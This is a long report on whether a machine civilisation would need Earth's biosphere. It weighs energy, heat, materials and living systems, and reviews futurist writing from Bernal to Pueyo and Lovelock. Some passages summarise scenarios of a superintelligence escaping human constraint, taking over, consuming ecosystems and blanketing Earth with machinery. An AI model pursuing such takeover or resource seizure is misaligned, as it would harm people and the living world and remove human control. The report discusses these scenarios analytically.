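# Would a machine civilisation need Earth's biosphere? Heat, materials and energy as limits on the long-run future

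## The question and the quantities behind it

The question of whether a machine civilisation would need Earth's living systems in the long run draws on thermodynamics, Earth system science, industrial ecology and research on artificial intelligence (AI). AI software runs on hardware that wears out, uses power and gives off heat, so machines that did most of the world's thinking and production would still need replacement parts, electricity and cooling. Today's machines get these from an industry that humans run, on a planet where living things supply the oxygen and help to regulate the climate. The dispute is over how much of this arrangement machines would have to keep, and for how long.

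### Terms

In this report, the biosphere means all living things on Earth and the cycles of carbon, water, oxygen and nutrients they take part in. An essay on an Oregon State University blog, *Differentiating the Concepts of Biosphere, Technosphere, and Technobiosphere*, traces the idea to the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who emphasised in the early twentieth century that living things absorb solar energy and use it to build and maintain order in the form of biomass. The technosphere is the industrial counterpart, made up of all machines, buildings and infrastructure and the flows of energy and material that keep them running.

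Earth system scientists sometimes define both the biosphere and the technosphere more narrowly. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) counts only stocks of matter, not flows. It defines the biosphere as the sum of all organisms, and the technosphere as the non-food matter that people have extracted and transformed to serve human ends. This places a maize field in the biosphere and a pacemaker in the technosphere. It also places humans in the biosphere, so a machine economy that relied on human technicians would also rely on whatever fed them. The definition of the technosphere would have to drop its reference to human ends if machines began to build for their own purposes.

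Galbraith and colleagues estimate the mass of the technosphere at about 1 trillion tonnes, close to the dry mass of all living things. Buildings make up roughly half of it and transport infrastructure a third, while vehicles, vessels and machinery make up less than 2 percent. The total has grown by an average of more than 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling about every 20 years. People also already depend on the technosphere, since without it no more than a few million could have food, drinking water or shelter.

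A superintelligence is a machine intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A machine-dominated civilisation is one in which machines do most of the thinking and physical work, whether or not humans survive or stay in charge. Either could exist without the other. Large numbers of fairly ordinary AI systems and robots could do most of the world's work, and a superintelligence could exist for a time in an economy that still depended on human labour. A more intelligent system might design a better machine or mine, but it would be subject to the same laws of energy and matter.

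### Four constraints and three meanings of "need"

Such a civilisation could face four separate problems on Earth. It might have to maintain living systems, if something it used came only from them. It would have to find materials and, as good deposits ran down, recover them from its own scrap. Its energy supply would have to last as long as the civilisation did. And it would have to avoid disrupting the planet so badly that its own installations failed, for example through flooding or overheating.

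A machine civilisation could meet some of these constraints without meeting others. A factory complex on a sterile Earth might have ample sunlight and metal and no use for a forest, while another might look after its forests and still run out of copper. Easing one constraint can also make another harder to meet. With enough energy, machines could extract metal from very poor rock, but the planet would then have more heat to shed.

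The word "need" can also mean three different things here. Machines may be unable to keep running without something. They may be able to replace it, but only with substitutes that take more resources. Or they may value it and use resources to keep it, although nothing they do requires it.

Machines that use fresh water for cooling would depend little on living things to supply it. A power station or data centre has to get rid of heat, and evaporating fresh water is an effective way to do it. Figures in Kleidon's *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022) imply that each litre carries off about 2,500 kilojoules. But seawater or moving air can also take the heat away, and rain would fall on a lifeless Earth as long as it had oceans and sunlight. Plants do increase the supply of water vapour, since Kleidon estimates that deep-rooted vegetation raises evaporation from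 land by about 12 percent by drawing on water stored in the soil during dry seasons.

River water takes less energy to supply than desalinated seawater, because the Sun has already removed the salt and lifted the water inland. Even so, membrane desalination uses only about 4 kilojoules per litre in Kleidon's figures, less than one six-hundredth of the heat that the litre removes when it evaporates. Solar panels covering 177,000 square kilometres could power enough desalination to match the flow of all the world's rivers. Pumping a litre one kilometre uphill takes at least another 10 kilojoules. Membranes, pipes and pumps also need materials and upkeep, which the energy figures don't include, so a machine civilisation near a clean river would probably still use the river.

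If the machines valued the river, they might leave it and its fish alone and run entirely on desalinated seawater, regardless of these numbers. Their builders might have given them that goal, or they might have come to it some other way. We can use physics to settle whether machines depend on a living system, but whether using it is the cheapest option depends on engineering and prices, which change. Whether machines would value it depends on their goals, which we can't learn by measuring rivers. The claim "Machines would not need the biosphere" can therefore be true if "need" means that they depend on it, but false if "need" means that using it is their cheapest option.

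### Open to energy, nearly closed to matter

Earth exchanges a great deal of energy with its surroundings but very little matter. *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) describes the planet's surface as "materially closed" and "energetically open". About 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight arrive at the top of the atmosphere, and nearly the same power leaves. Heat from Earth's interior adds about 10¹³ watts and the tides about 10¹² watts. Matter arrives mainly as meteorites and dust, at about one kilogram a second, while human industry moves more than a million kilograms a second. A little gas escapes to space. For most purposes, any civilisation on Earth has to work with the atoms already on the planet, unless it brings in material from elsewhere in the solar system.

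A metal's atoms survive use, but corrosion, wear and dumping scatter them, and gathering them again takes energy. Halloy and colleagues therefore distinguish stocks from fluxes. A stock is a finite reserve that can run out, such as an ore body or a uranium deposit. A flux is a recurrent flow, such as sunlight or rainfall, that users can tap for as long as it lasts, but only at a limited rate.

Unlike metal, energy cannot be recovered and reused after it has done its work. The first law of thermodynamics conserves its quantity, but under the second law its quality declines. Kleidon (2023) traces this decline across the whole planet in *Working at the limit*. Sunlight leaves the Sun at about 5,500 °C. Earth absorbs it at everyday temperatures and radiates the same amount of energy back to space as infrared light, at an average of about −18 °C. This drop in temperature makes work possible. Wind,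 photosynthesis and solar panels all depend on it, and the work they yield then turns into heat.

The same thing happens inside a machine. A processor's resistance turns electrical energy into heat, which a fan or water loop carries outdoors. Friction turns a motor's output into heat, and walls warm as they absorb lamplight. A small part of the energy stays stored for a while, such as the energy in refined aluminium, which remains there until the metal corrodes. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) therefore treats the heat that a technological society releases as roughly equal to the energy it uses. Since Earth sits in a vacuum, it can lose this heat only by radiating it, and to radiate more it has to become warmer.

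Energy statistics use a similar phrase in a narrower sense. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the think tank Ember counts two-thirds of the world's energy supply as "wasted as heat". That figure covers energy lost before it does anything useful, for instance in engines and power stations. The remaining third also becomes heat after it is used.

How much heat a civilisation adds to the planet also depends on its energy source. Fuels and nuclear reactors release energy as heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the planet. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have heated the surface anyway, and they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the surface they cover.

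### The reference figures and the Kardashev scale

World energy supply was 600.3 exajoules in 2025, according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts), or about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The total varies slightly with accounting conventions and is often rounded to 20 terawatts. Gurses puts data centres' electricity use at an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 130 gigawatts including losses in generation and delivery. The larger figure is so far only 0.7 percent of world energy supply.

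The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets the standard values for the Sun's total output, 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, and for sunlight at Earth's distance, 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc with a quarter of the globe's surface area, so the average over the globe is about 340 watts per square metre, or 173,000 terawatts in all. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 percent. The planet absorbs the other 121,000 terawatts, more than 6,000 times the power humans use.

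The power captured by photosynthesis is less certain. Halloy and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate of 10¹⁴ watts, or 100 terawatts. For land alone, Kleidon derives about 150 terawatts from observed evaporation. Plants use roughly half of that for their own upkeep, leaving about 75 terawatts, whereas Kleidon's modelled estimate is 112 terawatts after upkeep. Human energy use is thus about a fifth of what living things capture, within roughly a factor of two.

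Plants are also poor solar collectors. They turn only about 0.6 percent of the sunlight absorbed by the land surface into chemical energy, mainly because they lose water whenever they take in carbon dioxide. Kleidon calculates that solar panels of 20 percent efficiency could meet a human energy demand of 18 terawatts from 550,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of France. Machines could therefore collect sunlight better themselves than by relying on the biosphere.

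Writers on distant civilisations usually place such figures on the Kardashev scale, after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 sorted hypothetical civilisations by the power they used. His Type I had a technological level close to that of Earth in his own day, which he put at 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II commanded the output of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. The now familiar reading of Type I, as a civilisation that uses all the power its planet receives from its star, came later, and Gurses cites 1994 as the earliest known instance. Most calculations now use a continuous index,

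K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. Type I then falls at 10¹⁶ watts and Type II at 10²⁶.

| Flow of energy | Terawatts | Watts per square metre of Earth | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025, with generating losses | 0.13 | 0.0003 | 0.51 |
| All human use in 2025 | 19 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Photosynthesis (order of magnitude) | 100 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Type I on the continuous index | 10,000 | 20 | 1.00 |
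| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 121,000 | 240 | 1.11 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 173,000 | 340 | 1.12 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | – | 2.06 |

The index is logarithmic, so humanity, at 0.73, would have to multiply its power use more than 500 times to reach Type I. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which is why so many schemes for the far future involve leaving the planet's surface. Definitions vary, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives a range of 0.55 to 0.76 for present-day humanity. It projects that humanity will reach Type I around 2500 if growth continues at the rate seen since 1975.

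That date is an extrapolation, and the scale does not predict how energy use will grow. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) recasts the scale as a "luminosity limit", the most power that a civilisation could draw from starlight within a given region of space. The same paper lists ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now. Only one passes Type I, and two use less energy than people do today. The scale also leaves out materials, which are as necessary to a technosphere as power.

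### Three horizons

The answer depends heavily on the timescale. Over the next few decades, machines would have to use the industry they inherited, and the main question is whether they could run it without people. There is not yet a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with the chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots to keep copying themselves if every human died. The inherited energy supply is also largely biological in origin. Fossil fuels, which provided 86 percent of the world's energy in 2025 by the Energy Institute's count, formed from the products of ancient photosynthesis, and burning them uses oxygen that photosynthesis also made. Halloy and colleagues estimate that fossil carbon stored energy at a rate of about 10⁹ watts as it built up. People now consume it more than ten thousand times faster, so machines could not rely on it indefinitely.

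Over centuries, growth becomes the main concern. If power use rose by 1 percent a year, it would multiply about 21,000 times in a thousand years. Starting from today's 19 terawatts, it would reach about 400,000 terawatts, more than twice all the sunlight that falls on Earth. Balbi and Lingam find that growth at about this rate would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years through waste heat alone. But growth may not continue for that long. A forecast from the 1970s assumed 7 percent a year, as *Projections of Earth's technosphere* notes, whereas recent rates are nearer 2 percent and could fall to zero.

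Over hundreds of millions of years, even a steady civilisation faces problems that are not noticeable on shorter timescales. The Sun slowly brightens, small losses in recycling add up, and any stock in regular use runs out unless something replenishes it. Flows that look negligible today also become significant. At one kilogram a second, meteorites and dust would bring in about three times the mass of the present technosphere over 100 million years, although most of it would fall into the sea or be scattered thinly over the land. A machine civilisation might depend on human-run mines in its first decades, do without them two centuries later, and have to manage the planet's exposure to sunlight long after that.

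No one can check any of this against a real example, because Earth is the only planet known to have technology, and humans built and still maintain all of it. Looking at other planets may not help much. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), a later study of how such scenarios might appear through a telescope, notes as a limitation of its own method that an alien technosphere could have little or nothing in common with today's Earth. The evidence is therefore indirect. Physical calculations can set limits that hold for any civilisation, whatever it is made of, but they cannot show how close one would come to those limits. Measurements of present industry are far more detailed, but they describe machines designed on the assumption that people would look after them.

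## What writers on the distant future assume

People have written about machine civilisations for almost a century. Most wanted to know how far humanity could spread, how astronomers might detect aliens, or what a superintelligence might do. Few asked whether such a civilisation would need a biosphere, and they discussed energy, materials, heat and living things only where these came up. Their work is therefore weak evidence about these constraints, but it shows which ones someone has analysed. Some authors calculate a constraint and give a figure that readers can check, while others name a technology that would overcome it or don't mention the constraint at all.

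### Energy and matter

The physicist J. D. Bernal raised all four constraints in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* in 1929. He started from his estimate that one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth. He proposed that people move into hollow globes about ten miles across, built mainly from asteroids and each housing perhaps 20,000 or 30,000 people. A globe's skin would collect sunlight and shed surplus heat. The next layer would hold stores of solid oxygen, ice and carbon, and the layer beneath that would hold machinery to turn all waste back into something usable. Bernal reasoned that the globe had to replace the whole Earth, and that in it "nothing can afford to be permanently wasted".

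That list covers nearly everything needed to live without a biosphere, but Bernal gave a figure only for the sunlight. He didn't estimate how much energy the recycling would use or how much material it would lose.

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson assumed that matter and energy are the two things that ultimately limit a technological species. Growth of 1 percent a year would multiply its industry about a trillion times in 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a shell two or three metres thick. The shell would radiate the Sun's energy away at between 200 and 300 kelvins (−73 to 27 °C), and Dyson wanted astronomers to look for that infrared radiation.

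Dyson calculated the energy, the heat and the total mass. He didn't break the mass down by element, although Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. He assumed the living systems would work, writing that the shell "could be made comfortably habitable" and calling the result an "artificial biosphere". Later writers usually replace the shell with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star.

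The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the reasoning to many stars in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), an essay on what is lost by delaying space colonisation. He took 10¹³ stars in our local supercluster of galaxies, assumed each could power a planet-sized computer doing 10⁴² operations a second, and divided the total by 10¹⁷ operations a second for one human brain. This gave a loss of about 10³⁸ potential human lives for each century of delay. The star count is a rough calculation, but the estimate for the computers assumes advanced molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build with molecular precision, and does not account for the spare parts they would need.

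*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from the research group Forethought, applies the method to AI hardware. It estimates that sunlight on Earth could provide about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures now, with another factor of a billion available in space. The economy now captures 19 terawatts, so 3,000 times that is 57,000 terawatts, nearly half of all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If the multiple refers to electricity alone, the total would be about a fifth of that. Collectors on such a scale would shade much of the planet's land or sea, and the note doesn't discuss what would happen to the life there.

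MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), also at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years and that an industrial explosion would probably follow. They worry that institutions might not keep up. Their "grand challenges" include AI takeover, new weapons and the governance of space, where they foresee races to seize resources, but the list has no heading for heat, recycling or the biosphere. They expect progress to be slower where it depends on expensive or slow experiments, which would seem to include much of mining and manufacturing.

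### Taking Mercury apart

The most detailed example in this literature comes from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is likely. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a single civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, using about six hours of the Sun's output. Collecting that output would take a Dyson swarm, which they proposed building out of Mercury.

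The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into usable power. A tenth of that power launches material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram, and the rest is used for refining or lost. Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, and turning each load into collectors in orbit takes five years. These collectors beam their power back to Mercury, so the next load is larger.

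The figures given allow a rough check of how fast this would happen. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,200 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels can power the launch of some 34 kilograms of material a second. That comes to more than 5 million tonnes over five years. Half of it is usable, enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors at the planned 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Six such rounds, each multiplying the collector area by about 700, would surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is removed in the last four years.

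They wrote that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop is possible, and the arithmetic supports this up to a point. If each round achieved a hundredth as much, the job would still take only about a century.

But only the collectors multiply in this loop. The mines, refineries, launchers and robots, and the chips that control them, would have to multiply at the same pace, and in the model they have no mass and never wear out. In the final four years they would be moving more than 10¹⁵ kilograms a second, roughly a billion times as much as human industry moves now. Armstrong and Sandberg account for all this by assuming that any task people can perform, including building factories, can be automated.

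The plan would also overheat Mercury. *Eternity in six hours* mentions the difficulty of cooling the planet's core but has no heat budget for the surface. A pseudonymous blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, provides one. If the Sun's whole output ended up as heat on Mercury, the planet would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000. The launchers therefore have to run at lower power. The post assumes that for every joule spent on lifting material, another joule becomes heat on the ground. On that assumption, dismantling the planet takes about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 kelvins, 850 years at 2,000 kelvins (still hot enough to melt rock and iron), and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvins.

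This is a serious objection to dismantling Mercury in 31 years, but a much weaker one to building the swarm, which may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg got 3.9 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of Mercury over the sphere, so the figure is not an estimate of how much a collector must weigh. They thought the most likely design was a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by struts. If collectors were a hundred times lighter than the plan's average, machines would have to lift only 1 percent of Mercury, using less than 2 percent of the energy, and the 850 years would shrink to about 14. A contributor to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, rebuilt the model with refining costs and other sources of material and similarly concluded that Mercury is unlikely to be destroyed but a swarm may be easier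 to build than people had thought. The contributor had not released the model, so this is weak evidence by itself.

### Where the heat goes

Of these writers, the economist Robin Hanson has paid the most attention to cooling. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of "ems", software copies of human brains, whose economy doubles about once a month. Ems run on hardware packed into dense cities. According to the *Reason* review of the book, "Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World", Hanson expects these cities to be near the poles and by the sea, where cooling is easier.

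On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains why heat would be a harder problem than power. We can imagine compact reactors and superconducting cables, but it is hard to think of a new way to absorb heat and carry it away. The best large-scale method is still to push a cool fluid past the hardware. He concludes that pipes for the fluid would fill about half the volume of a city crammed with computers. This engineering estimate covers only moving heat out of the city. The sea or polar air that absorbed the heat would still have to pass it on to space, and if the economy kept doubling every month, the planet would soon warm.

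Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, met the same difficulty when studying the physics of planet-sized computers. A compact computer communicates quickly within itself and is easy to power, but it is hard to cool. Spreading it out makes cooling easier but communication slower. Sandberg also calculated that a solid diamond computer would start to collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, when it would contain more than twice the Earth's mass in carbon. He left aside the limits on how such a machine could act on the physical world around it, though he called them "obviously important".

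The inventor Ray Kurzweil relies on efficiency instead. In *Ray Kurzweil on future energy*, he argues that better chips will largely offset the growth in computing, and that tabletop nanofactories will waste far less energy than an industry that moves bulk materials. He also expects these factories to capture and reuse their waste heat. Reuse would lower the power a factory draws, but Kurzweil expects computation to grow faster than efficiency, so by his own forecast total power use would keep rising.

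Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) also mentions heat, but only as a background detail. In one scenario, within days or weeks, an AI covers the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and supercomputers that have cooling towers. Like Hanson's pipes, the towers would only move the heat outdoors.

In chapter 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a superintelligence that pushes its technology towards the limits of physics. Their online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, lists the technologies involved. One is boiling the oceans to carry heat away, for which they refer readers to Robert Freitas's work on ecophagy, the consumption of ecosystems by self-replicating machines. For energy they suggest star lifting, in which machines pull hydrogen out of a star and fuse it in reactors that capture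 nearly all the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares do consider heat, but their AI has no interest in avoiding disruption to the planet because it needs only its own equipment to survive.

### What happens to living things

None of these writers calculates what machines would get from the biosphere, and most assume they would get nothing. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the usual reason in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), which is that people in space depend on massive machinery that imitates the Earth, while small probes already travel through vacuum and radiation unharmed. He expected robot mines and factories on the Moon or the asteroids to be a lucrative investment once the robots were good enough. The probes are evidence that machines can operate without a biosphere, but they were built in factories on Earth and make no parts of their own.

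Moravec later developed these ideas in the books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in a long essay, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). In the essay, a small "seed" colony lands on an asteroid and uses local material and sunlight to grow to almost any size. On Earth, robots make goods on demand and break them back down into raw materials after use. Humans vote to tax large and dangerous industrial plants so heavily that industry moves into space, and those who wish to can live in ecological preserves. The biosphere survives in this scheme because human law protects it. The machines do not need it in any of the three senses of the word, except that their customers live there.

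Moravec does not expect the arrangement to last for ever either. His *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, contrasts "tame" superintelligences, which would look after humans for a while, with "wild" ones beyond human constraint, to whom he thinks the future belongs. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in an archive at Elon University, he describes abandoned research stations turning into self-sustaining wildlife in space and threatening to convert all local material into machines. He comes nearest to treating materials as scarce in the essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, where he expects competition to depend on ever more refined uses of matter that somebody already holds.

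Bernal imagined that people who moved to the globes would leave the Earth to those who loved "primitive nature", and that much of it could go wild again once it no longer had to grow so much food. In a later chapter, he describes the planet as a possible "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants never notice they are in one. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expects technology to repair the environment, with intelligent nanorobots spreading through it and overcoming pollution.

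Hanson is less reassuring about nature's future. He describes foragers, farmers and industry as each displacing more of nature than the last, and emulated minds, or "ems", would not need it for food or air. Ems might leave plenty of land alone by crowding into a few cold coastal cities, but they would do so because they need cooling.

The table sets out how each author deals with the four constraints.

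| Work | Living systems | Materials | Energy | Heat and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernal | Assumes sealed globes can replace them | Assumes asteroid material and complete recycling | Calculates Earth's share of sunlight; assumes collectors | Assumes globes radiate their heat |
| Dyson | Assumes an artificial biosphere | Calculates total mass, not elements | Calculates | Calculates the shell's temperature |
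| Moravec | Assumes machines need none; human law protects them | Assumes asteroid mining and robotic disassembly | Assumes sunlight in space | Assumes industry leaves Earth |
| Kurzweil | Assumes nanorobots clean up pollution | Assumes nanofactories | Assumes efficiency offsets most growth | Assumes factories reuse heat |
| Bostrom, "Astronomical Waste" | Leaves out | Assumes molecular nanotechnology | Calculates from the number of stars | Leaves out |
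| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Describes their loss, but no cost to machines | Assumes nanotechnology | Calculates from stars within reach | Mentions cooling towers |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | Leaves out | Calculates mass; assumes refining and automation | Calculates | Mentions a hot core; no heat budget |
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* | Assumes ems need none | Assumes supply keeps up with growth | Assumes compact sources | Estimates cooling for cities, not the planet |
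| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Not among their listed challenges | Treat space resources as a question of governance | Ceiling calculated in Forethought's note | Not among their listed challenges |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, with supplement | Assume machines consume them | Assume molecular machines | Assume star lifting | Assume oceans serve as coolant |

Energy is the constraint these writers calculate most often, probably because it takes only one multiplication by the Sun's output. When they count matter at all, they count total mass, as if all of Mercury or Jupiter were made of the materials the machines need. Only Dyson traces the waste heat until it radiates into space.

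### Pueyo's argument

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo starts from economics instead. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), he imagines that engineers have worked out how to give a superintelligence the goals they want, and then release it into a barely regulated market. He asks what would stop the economy from growing, and who would benefit if it kept growing.

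The argument begins with selection among firms. A firm grows mainly by reinvesting what it keeps, so competition favours firms that keep more. For the economy as a whole,

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes,

where output depends on natural resources, labour, capital and the state of the environment. Two things normally hold firms back, politics and the limits of their technology. The thought experiment removes the first by assumption, and superintelligence removes most of the second. Firms then push every term on the right in the direction that helps them grow, whatever their programmers intended.

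Pueyo next considers which physical limits would remain. Ores that people have scattered can be gathered again, given enough energy. Living resources may also become replaceable this way, if nanotechnology or genetic engineering can copy whatever buyers want from them. Many separate shortages would then become a single shortage of energy. But waste heat limits energy use too, whether the energy comes from coal, fusion or power beamed down from space. Superintelligence would raise the economy's limits at first, but faster growth could soon use up the gain.

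In Pueyo's account, greater efficiency wouldn't protect the biosphere. When a process needs less of a resource, firms can afford to run more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. The effect would be extreme among firms that reinvest everything in growth, and Pueyo equates the outcome with "generalized ecological disruption".

The last step of Pueyo's argument is that human bodies consist of common elements that nature already recycles, whereas most current machines use scarce elements and scatter them. If energy set all prices, humans might therefore remain the cheaper option for simple work, though only at subsistence wages. Owners would fare no better, because firms that paid dividends to households would lose out to firms that didn't. Pueyo also disputes Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* that even a tiny share of an astronomical income would make everyone rich, since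 a tiny share would buy very little food if the growth were in online services and food stayed scarce.

Pueyo gives no figures, so the paper can't show how soon the ceiling would arrive or whether scarce elements would make machines expensive. The argument also depends on many firms continuing to compete. Pueyo allows that automated firms might cooperate on shared problems such as resource shortages, and a single AI in control of the economy would have no competitors. It might still want to grow, but only because of its goals.

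Pueyo agrees with the futurists on much of the physics. If energy can eventually replace anything that buyers now get from other species, machines wouldn't strictly depend on the biosphere. He disagrees with the futurists about what an economy does when it no longer has to keep something alive. He proposes a political remedy, an economy that rewards firms for using less and sharing more, and he thinks the change has to come well before superintelligence.

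### Arguing from the limit

Pueyo finds "extreme technological enthusiasm" in the hope of a world run by friendly superintelligence, but some of the works in the table are open about how limited their claims are, and it would be unfair to say that they assume their constraints away. Dyson wrote that he wasn't predicting what would happen in our solar system, only describing what might have happened in others. He had to show that the energy and mass were available to justify a search for infrared sources, but he could leave out the engineering details. Forethought says it studies physical limits because they are easier to analyse. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means asking what known physics allows and future people could plausibly reach. They admit that estimating whether, when and how anybody could build such machines is much harder than working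 out what physics allows.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their final chapter in a similar way. They call every technology in it speculative, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would end up near the physical limits than how it would get there. They add that exactly how near doesn't matter, because the consequences would reach beyond the Earth either way. This is reasonable as an argument about what is at stake.

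It works less well when a conclusion gives a date or concerns the early years. The 31-year timeline for Mercury starts with a square kilometre of panels and a working mine already on the planet. Bostrom's "days or weeks" are counted from the point when the nanotechnological factories exist. Both leave out the period that begins with today's industry, when machines would still depend on human technicians and on the biosphere.

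The best argument these writers give for compact machines that copy themselves is that such machines already exist in nature. A cell of the gut bacterium *E. coli* weighs about half a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself. The smallest acorns weigh a gram, and Armstrong and Sandberg describe an acorn as "a solar powered machine that constructs a giant factory to produce more acorns". They assume that over the long term people can do anything nature does, and describe a probe whose self-copying core weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Yudkowsky and Soares point to ribosomes, the protein factories inside cells, and note that researchers are already working on synthetic ones.

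No law of physics forbids a small object from copying itself using sunlight and the matter around it, since acorns do it every year. But they rely on their surroundings for soil, water and oxygen, and fungi and bacteria break down the leaves the oak drops, so an oak doesn't recycle all its own materials. The biosphere as a whole is the only system known to have done that for hundreds of millions of years, and it has a dry mass of around a trillion tonnes.

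No organism has ever refined aluminium or grown a processor. Living things copy themselves with wet chemistry, mostly from a few common elements, so they are no precedent for a compact machine that can reproduce a chip factory. Armstrong and Sandberg also allow for self-copying machines that are engineered cells or modified animal brains. Living things would be a much closer precedent for these, but the resulting civilisation would be partly biological and would have to maintain its own living systems.

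They also concede that an asteroid is less hospitable than a patch of earth, and that no engineering path yet leads to the smallest self-copying machines that theorists have designed. Their upper bound on size is a 500-tonne replicator that Freitas designed in 1980 using deliberately cautious assumptions. Replacing the 30-gram version with this one raises the energy needed for the fusion-powered launch from six hours of the Sun's output to 11,400 years of it. Either figure is short enough when the question is why aliens have not arrived in billions of years. But Freitas's design needs 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fuel so slowly, and machines that had just lost their human technicians could not wait that long for spare parts.

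## Arguments that machines need living things, or cannot coexist with them

Most futurists leave living things out of their plans for machines, but two arguments consider life directly and reach opposite conclusions. James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed Gaia theory, argued that intelligent machines would need life to keep the Earth cool. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, a research coordinator at the training programme AI Safety Camp, argue that self-sustaining machines would eventually make the Earth lethal to all organic life.

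### Lovelock's partnership against the Sun

Gaia theory treats the Earth's rocks, air, oceans and organisms as a single system that keeps itself fit for life. Lovelock applied it to AI in *Novacene* (2019). The title is his name for an age of hyperintelligent beings, which he believed had already begun. He called these beings cyborgs, by which he meant self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials, not people with machine parts.

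The Sun brightens as it ages. Lovelock said in an interview, BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, that within several hundred million years it would give off more heat than life on Earth could take. He thinks living things help to keep the planet cool. Machines would therefore have a selfish reason to help keep life going, but only if they too would suffer in the heat and had nowhere better to go. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his book, he writes that "initially at least" machines will need humans and the whole organic world to go on regulating the climate.

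Astronomers agree that the Sun is brightening, though how long life has left is less certain. It is also less certain that life can keep cooling the Earth. Plants and soil organisms cool the planet largely by speeding up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and weakens the greenhouse effect. But carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, and plants need it to grow. As the Sun brightens, there will be less of it left to remove, so living things would lose much of their ability to cool the Earth at the time machines most wanted it.

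Machines could shade the planet instead. Lovelock conceded to BBC Science Focus that mirrors would be well within the cyborgs' abilities and that even humans might manage them. A rough calculation supports him. The Sun brightens by about 1 percent every 100 million years. Cancelling that much brightening would take at least 1.3 million square kilometres of shade between the Earth and the Sun, a little more than twice the area of France. At 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the figure for the solar collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the shade would weigh 5 billion tonnes, or half a percent of today's technosphere. Lifting it clear of the Earth's gravity would take at least half the energy that people now use in a year.

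Maintaining the shade would take more energy than building it. If the panels lasted 30 years, launching replacements would use energy at nearly 2 percent of the present world rate for as long as the shade was in service, and inefficient rockets would multiply that several times. Thin films could cut the energy needed by a factor of a thousand. Living things do have one advantage, which machines that doubted their own reliability might value. Forests and plankton replace themselves without a factory, whereas a shade would fail soon after its makers failed.

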